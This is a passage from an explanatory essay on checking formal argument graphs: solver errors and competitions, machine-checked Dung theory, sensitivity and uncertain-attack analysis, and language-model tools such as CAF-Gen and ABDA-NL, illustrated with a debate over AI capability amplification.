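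Solvers also make mistakes. In 2023 the organisers disqualified one from the track on assumption-based argumentation for wrong answers, and in 2025 two solvers gave conflicting answers about a case of sceptical acceptance in a changing framework. To catch such errors, the main track requires a solver that answers "yes" to a credulous question to supply an extension that contains the argument, and a solver that answers "no" to a sceptical question to supply one that doesn't. For preferred extensions in 2023, the organisers' program also looked for a larger extension, and a separate proof checker verified that there was none. However, the track doesn't require evidence for a "yes" to a sceptical question, which is the answer a cautious forecaster would most want to rely on.

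A solver's correct answer can also mislead when a record has no stable extension, because every argument is then trivially in all of them. Järvisalo and colleagues give an example in which every argument is sceptically accepted for this reason. Suppose the amplification record also includes the ring of three AI monitors that each report the next as faulty. The record then has no stable extension, so a solver will correctly report that every stable extension contains both A and D, even though D attacks A. Anyone who uses stable extensions should therefore first check that at least one exists.

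### Checking the theory itself

In *A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic*, Steen and Fuenmayor (2021) used a proof assistant to check Dung's theory rather than a particular record. They wrote his definitions in Isabelle/HOL, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had used for the debate on climate engineering. Its automatic tools then proved most of the theory's basic results within seconds, including that every framework has a preferred extension and exactly one grounded extension.

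The model finder Nitpick also refuted plausible but false claims. Dung proved that if an admissible set defends an argument, the set remains admissible when one adds that argument. The corresponding claim for labels might be that if the arguments labelled "in" defend X, one can change X's label to "in" and leave all the other labels alone. In less than a second, Nitpick found a counterexample with three arguments:

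- W attacks V, and V attacks X.
- W is in, while V and X are undecided.

V attacks X, and W defends X by attacking V. X can be "in" only if V is "out", but V is still undecided. Steen and Fuenmayor corrected the claim so that X's attackers also become "out", and Isabelle verified the new version.

A machine can use the same definitions to generate extensions for small graphs, with extra conditions if needed. For example, a user could ask for an admissible set that contains A but not P. The amplification example has no such set, even if P and C attack each other, because only P attacks D. The defence of A in that record therefore depends entirely on proportionality. That dependence matters because the evidence for P is so thin.

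Steen and Fuenmayor don't intend their method for large frameworks, since higher-order provers may run forever on some questions. Its advantage is that the results follow from machine-checked definitions. An ordinary solver is faster, but its users must also trust its code.

### Contradictions among accepted conclusions

In Dung's theory, an extension contains no internal attacks by definition, so a program that has found one doesn't need to check it for consistency. When arguments have internal structure, a program can check consistency by collecting the conclusions of all the accepted arguments, applying the strict rules until nothing new appears, and looking for a statement and its negation. This takes polynomial time if the rules only combine simple statements, but requires a satisfiability solver if they include all of classical logic.

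ASPIC+ satisfies the rationality postulates under known conditions, so a contradiction in a grounded, preferred or stable extension means that the record violates one of those conditions or that the program has a bug. The absence of a contradiction shows only that the accepted conclusions are compatible with each other under the recorded rules, and they can still be false.

### Changing one attack

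A sensitivity check measures how much a verdict depends on each part of the record. In the original chain, C attacks P, P attacks D, D attacks A, and A is out. If we delete C's attack on P, both C and P are in, because nothing attacks either of them. P then puts D out, so A, which has no other attacker, is in. Deleting one attack changes A from rejected to accepted, even though all four arguments remain in the record.

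This arrow also has the least textual support, because the modeller had to add a step to make Allen and Greaves's complexity brake count against proportionality. The rejection of A depends entirely on that step.

A program can run the same check for every possible attack. Four arguments allow twelve attacks, not counting self-attacks, and the chain contains three of them. The table shows A's label in the grounded labelling after the program deletes one of those three or adds one of the other nine.

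| A's label | Delete this attack | Or add this attack |
|---|---|---|
| in | C on P; D on A | C on D |
| undecided | none | P on C; D on C; A on C; A on D |
| out | P on D | C on A; P on A; D on P; A on P |

Seven of the twelve changes alter A's label, but this number doesn't measure how doubtful the verdict is, because some of the changes make no sense. The complexity brake is closer to a reason for diminishing returns than a reason against them, so nobody would add an attack by C on D. An attack by P on C is plausible, since Chalmers could insist on it. A reader can judge the doubt better by asking which of the seven changes a reasonable person might make.

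Grounded extensions take little time to compute. Thirty arguments allow 870 possible attacks and about 378,000 pairs of changes, and a program that took a millisecond per pair could try them all in a little over six minutes. Harder questions take longer, but solvers can reuse earlier work. In the 2023 competition's track for changing frameworks, each test had 64 rounds, each with up to 16 acceptance questions followed by 32 changes. For sceptical acceptance under stable extensions, the best solver's score implies that it completed at least 279 of the 329 tests within 20 minutes each.

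Small changes have less effect when arguments have scores. Under DF-QuAD, with every base score at 0.5, deleting C's attack on P raises A's strength only from 0.3125 to 0.375. Sensitivity checks are therefore especially important for systems that only label arguments accepted, rejected or undecided, because a reader cannot tell from the label how close it is to changing.

### Uncertain attacks

A modeller who is unsure whether one argument attacks another can use an incomplete argumentation framework, which marks some attacks as definite and others as uncertain. Each way of including or omitting the uncertain attacks gives an ordinary framework, called a completion. An argument is possibly accepted if it is acceptable in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is acceptable in all of them. The next table lists every combination of the two attacks between P and C. In every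 combination, P attacks D and D attacks A.

| C attacks P | P attacks C | Preferred extensions | A's label in the grounded labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | {C, D} | out |
| yes | yes | {C, D} and {P, A} | undecided |
| no | no | {C, P, A} | in |
| no | yes | {P, A} | in |

Suppose C definitely attacks P, and only P's attack on C is uncertain. The top two rows are then the possible completions. In one, no preferred extension contains A, and in the other, one of the two preferred extensions contains it. A is therefore possibly accepted by a credulous reasoner, but a sceptical reasoner accepts it in neither completion. A forecaster who requires sceptical acceptance can leave A out without settling whether P attacks C, but a laboratory that prepares for anything a credulous reasoner would accept needs to settle it.

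If C's attack on P is also uncertain, as the weak textual support suggests, all four rows are possible and A can have any of the three labels. This result doesn't narrow down A's label, but it reflects the evidence better than the chain, in which A is out.

Missing preferences in ASPIC+ have the same effect as uncertain attacks. A modeller who doesn't know which of two conflicting rules is stronger also doesn't know which attacks succeed.

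The number of completions doubles with each uncertain attack, so ten uncertain attacks give 1,024. A program doesn't always have to try them all. To show that a credulous reasoner possibly accepts A, it only has to produce one completion and an admissible set in that completion that contains A, and both are easy to check. Necessary acceptance is usually harder to establish, because the program has to show that A is accepted in every completion.

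### Language models that build the graph

All these checks require a finished graph. Drawing one takes skill and time, so several research groups now use language models for at least part of the work.

CAF-Gen, which Baba and Chudziak presented in June 2026, converts essays to Carneades graphs. It starts from 402 persuasive essays in which people have marked the claims, the premises, and the supports and attacks between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as Creator, adds the type of each statement, the proof standards and the argument schemes. The same model, acting as Reviewer, then accepts the graph or returns it with comments, for up to five rounds.

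The Reviewer accepted 34.6% of the graphs at the first attempt and 91.3% by the end. The same language model wrote the graphs as the Creator and judged them as the Reviewer. The increase shows that the Creator could usually satisfy the Reviewer's objections after some revision, but accepted graphs could still be wrong, and later versions were not necessarily better than earlier ones.

A comparison with the human annotations gives some independent evidence. The accepted graphs kept 99% of the original supports and attacks, but only 67% of their relations were in the original. Some of the other third may be real connections that the annotators missed, and some may be invented. In a sensitive record, one invented attack is enough to change the verdict. The comparison also doesn't cover proof standards, because the essays had none, and the choice of proof standard for proportionality alone can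 decide whether Carneades accepts AI++.

Almost 45% of the Reviewer's comments concerned inconsistent structure or invalid links. A fixed program could have found many of these errors without a language model. In their later study, Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose checking each graph in layers. A fixed program would check the structure. A solver would then translate the graph into ASPIC+, reject it if it has no computable result, and flag it if its main claim is defeated or undecided. A language model would judge only what remains, such as whether an argument scheme suits the text, and people would decide any cases still unresolved. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet built or tested the solver layer.

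The proposed flag makes sense for a persuasive essay, whose author presumably meant to defend the main claim. It would be a false alarm for a map of a whole debate, because the chain from C to A is a good record of objections and replies even though A is out.

Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, give the language model a smaller role. Their program uses ASPIC−, a relative of ASPIC+, and computes the grounded extension. A user describes a new fact, assumption or rule in plain English, and the model proposes a formal version. A fixed program rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to rules that don't exist, and a second model call adds comments, such as noting a mismatch with the request. The user sees the proposal as both a sentence and a formula, and nothing changes until the user applies it. A fixed engine computes all the attacks and labels.

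The program also has a sensitivity check. Users can switch off an assumption or a defeasible rule and, before the change takes effect, see which conclusions it would alter. If the amplification dispute were entered in the program, someone could switch off the rule behind C to see whether A depends on it.

The largest built-in example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball, with 77 arguments and 24 attacks. In this record, the program accepts both that Popov has a legitimate claim to the ball and that Hayashi has one. Someone who assumes that only one person can have a legitimate claim will see a contradiction, but the program detects one only if the record includes that assumption as a rule.

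The model may translate the same request differently on two runs, for instance by reusing an existing statement in one and creating a new one in the other. Bowers and colleagues rely on the user to notice wrong translations, but they don't report testing how often users do. The program can also accept edits from AI agents acting for a user. An agent has to explicitly review and apply each proposal, but if no person is involved, a language model is again approving a language model's work, as in CAF-Gen.

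None of these studies used texts about AI risk. Baba and Chudziak used persuasive essays and short argumentative texts. Pirozelli and colleagues used a textbook on argumentation and standard test collections. Bowers and colleagues used a lawsuit and five smaller decisions from fields such as medicine and sport. Error rates could be higher for arguments about AI risk, because they are often longer, leave more premises unstated and use words such as "intelligence" in more than one sense.

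### Errors that pass every check

Suppose someone adds the argument that the laboratory has a new canteen and records it as an attack on A. The graph is well formed, the solver correctly labels A as out, and no accepted conclusion contradicts another. If A would otherwise be in, a sensitivity check will show that the attack changes A's status, but a person has to recognise that the canteen is irrelevant. A theorem prover would find no conflict between the canteen argument and A's premises, but anyone could add a premise that creates one.

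A graph can also misrepresent its source without breaking any rule. Chalmers raises diminishing returns as an objection and answers it with proportionality, so P attacks D. If a model reverses this arrow, D attacks both A and P, and A is out instead of in. Every sentence in the graph still comes from Chalmers, so a program that compares quotations with the text won't detect the error. If two people encode the text separately, a program can compare their graphs and list the differences that affect the verdict. But both people may misread the text in the same way, and sometimes the text is ambiguous about which way an arrow should point.

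The hardest error to find is a serious objection that nobody recorded, but a program can show where one would change the result. In the original chain, a new unanswered objection to C or D would put A in, while a new objection to P or A would leave A out. Anyone testing the rejection of A would therefore look for objections to C and D.

In this case they would find AI Impacts' complaint that Allen and Greaves give their claims too little support. If the modeller records it as an attack on C, then C is out, P is in, D is out and A is in. Whether a lack of support is enough to defeat C depends on who bears the burden of proof. No program could have discovered this complaint from the four arguments and three attacks in the chain.
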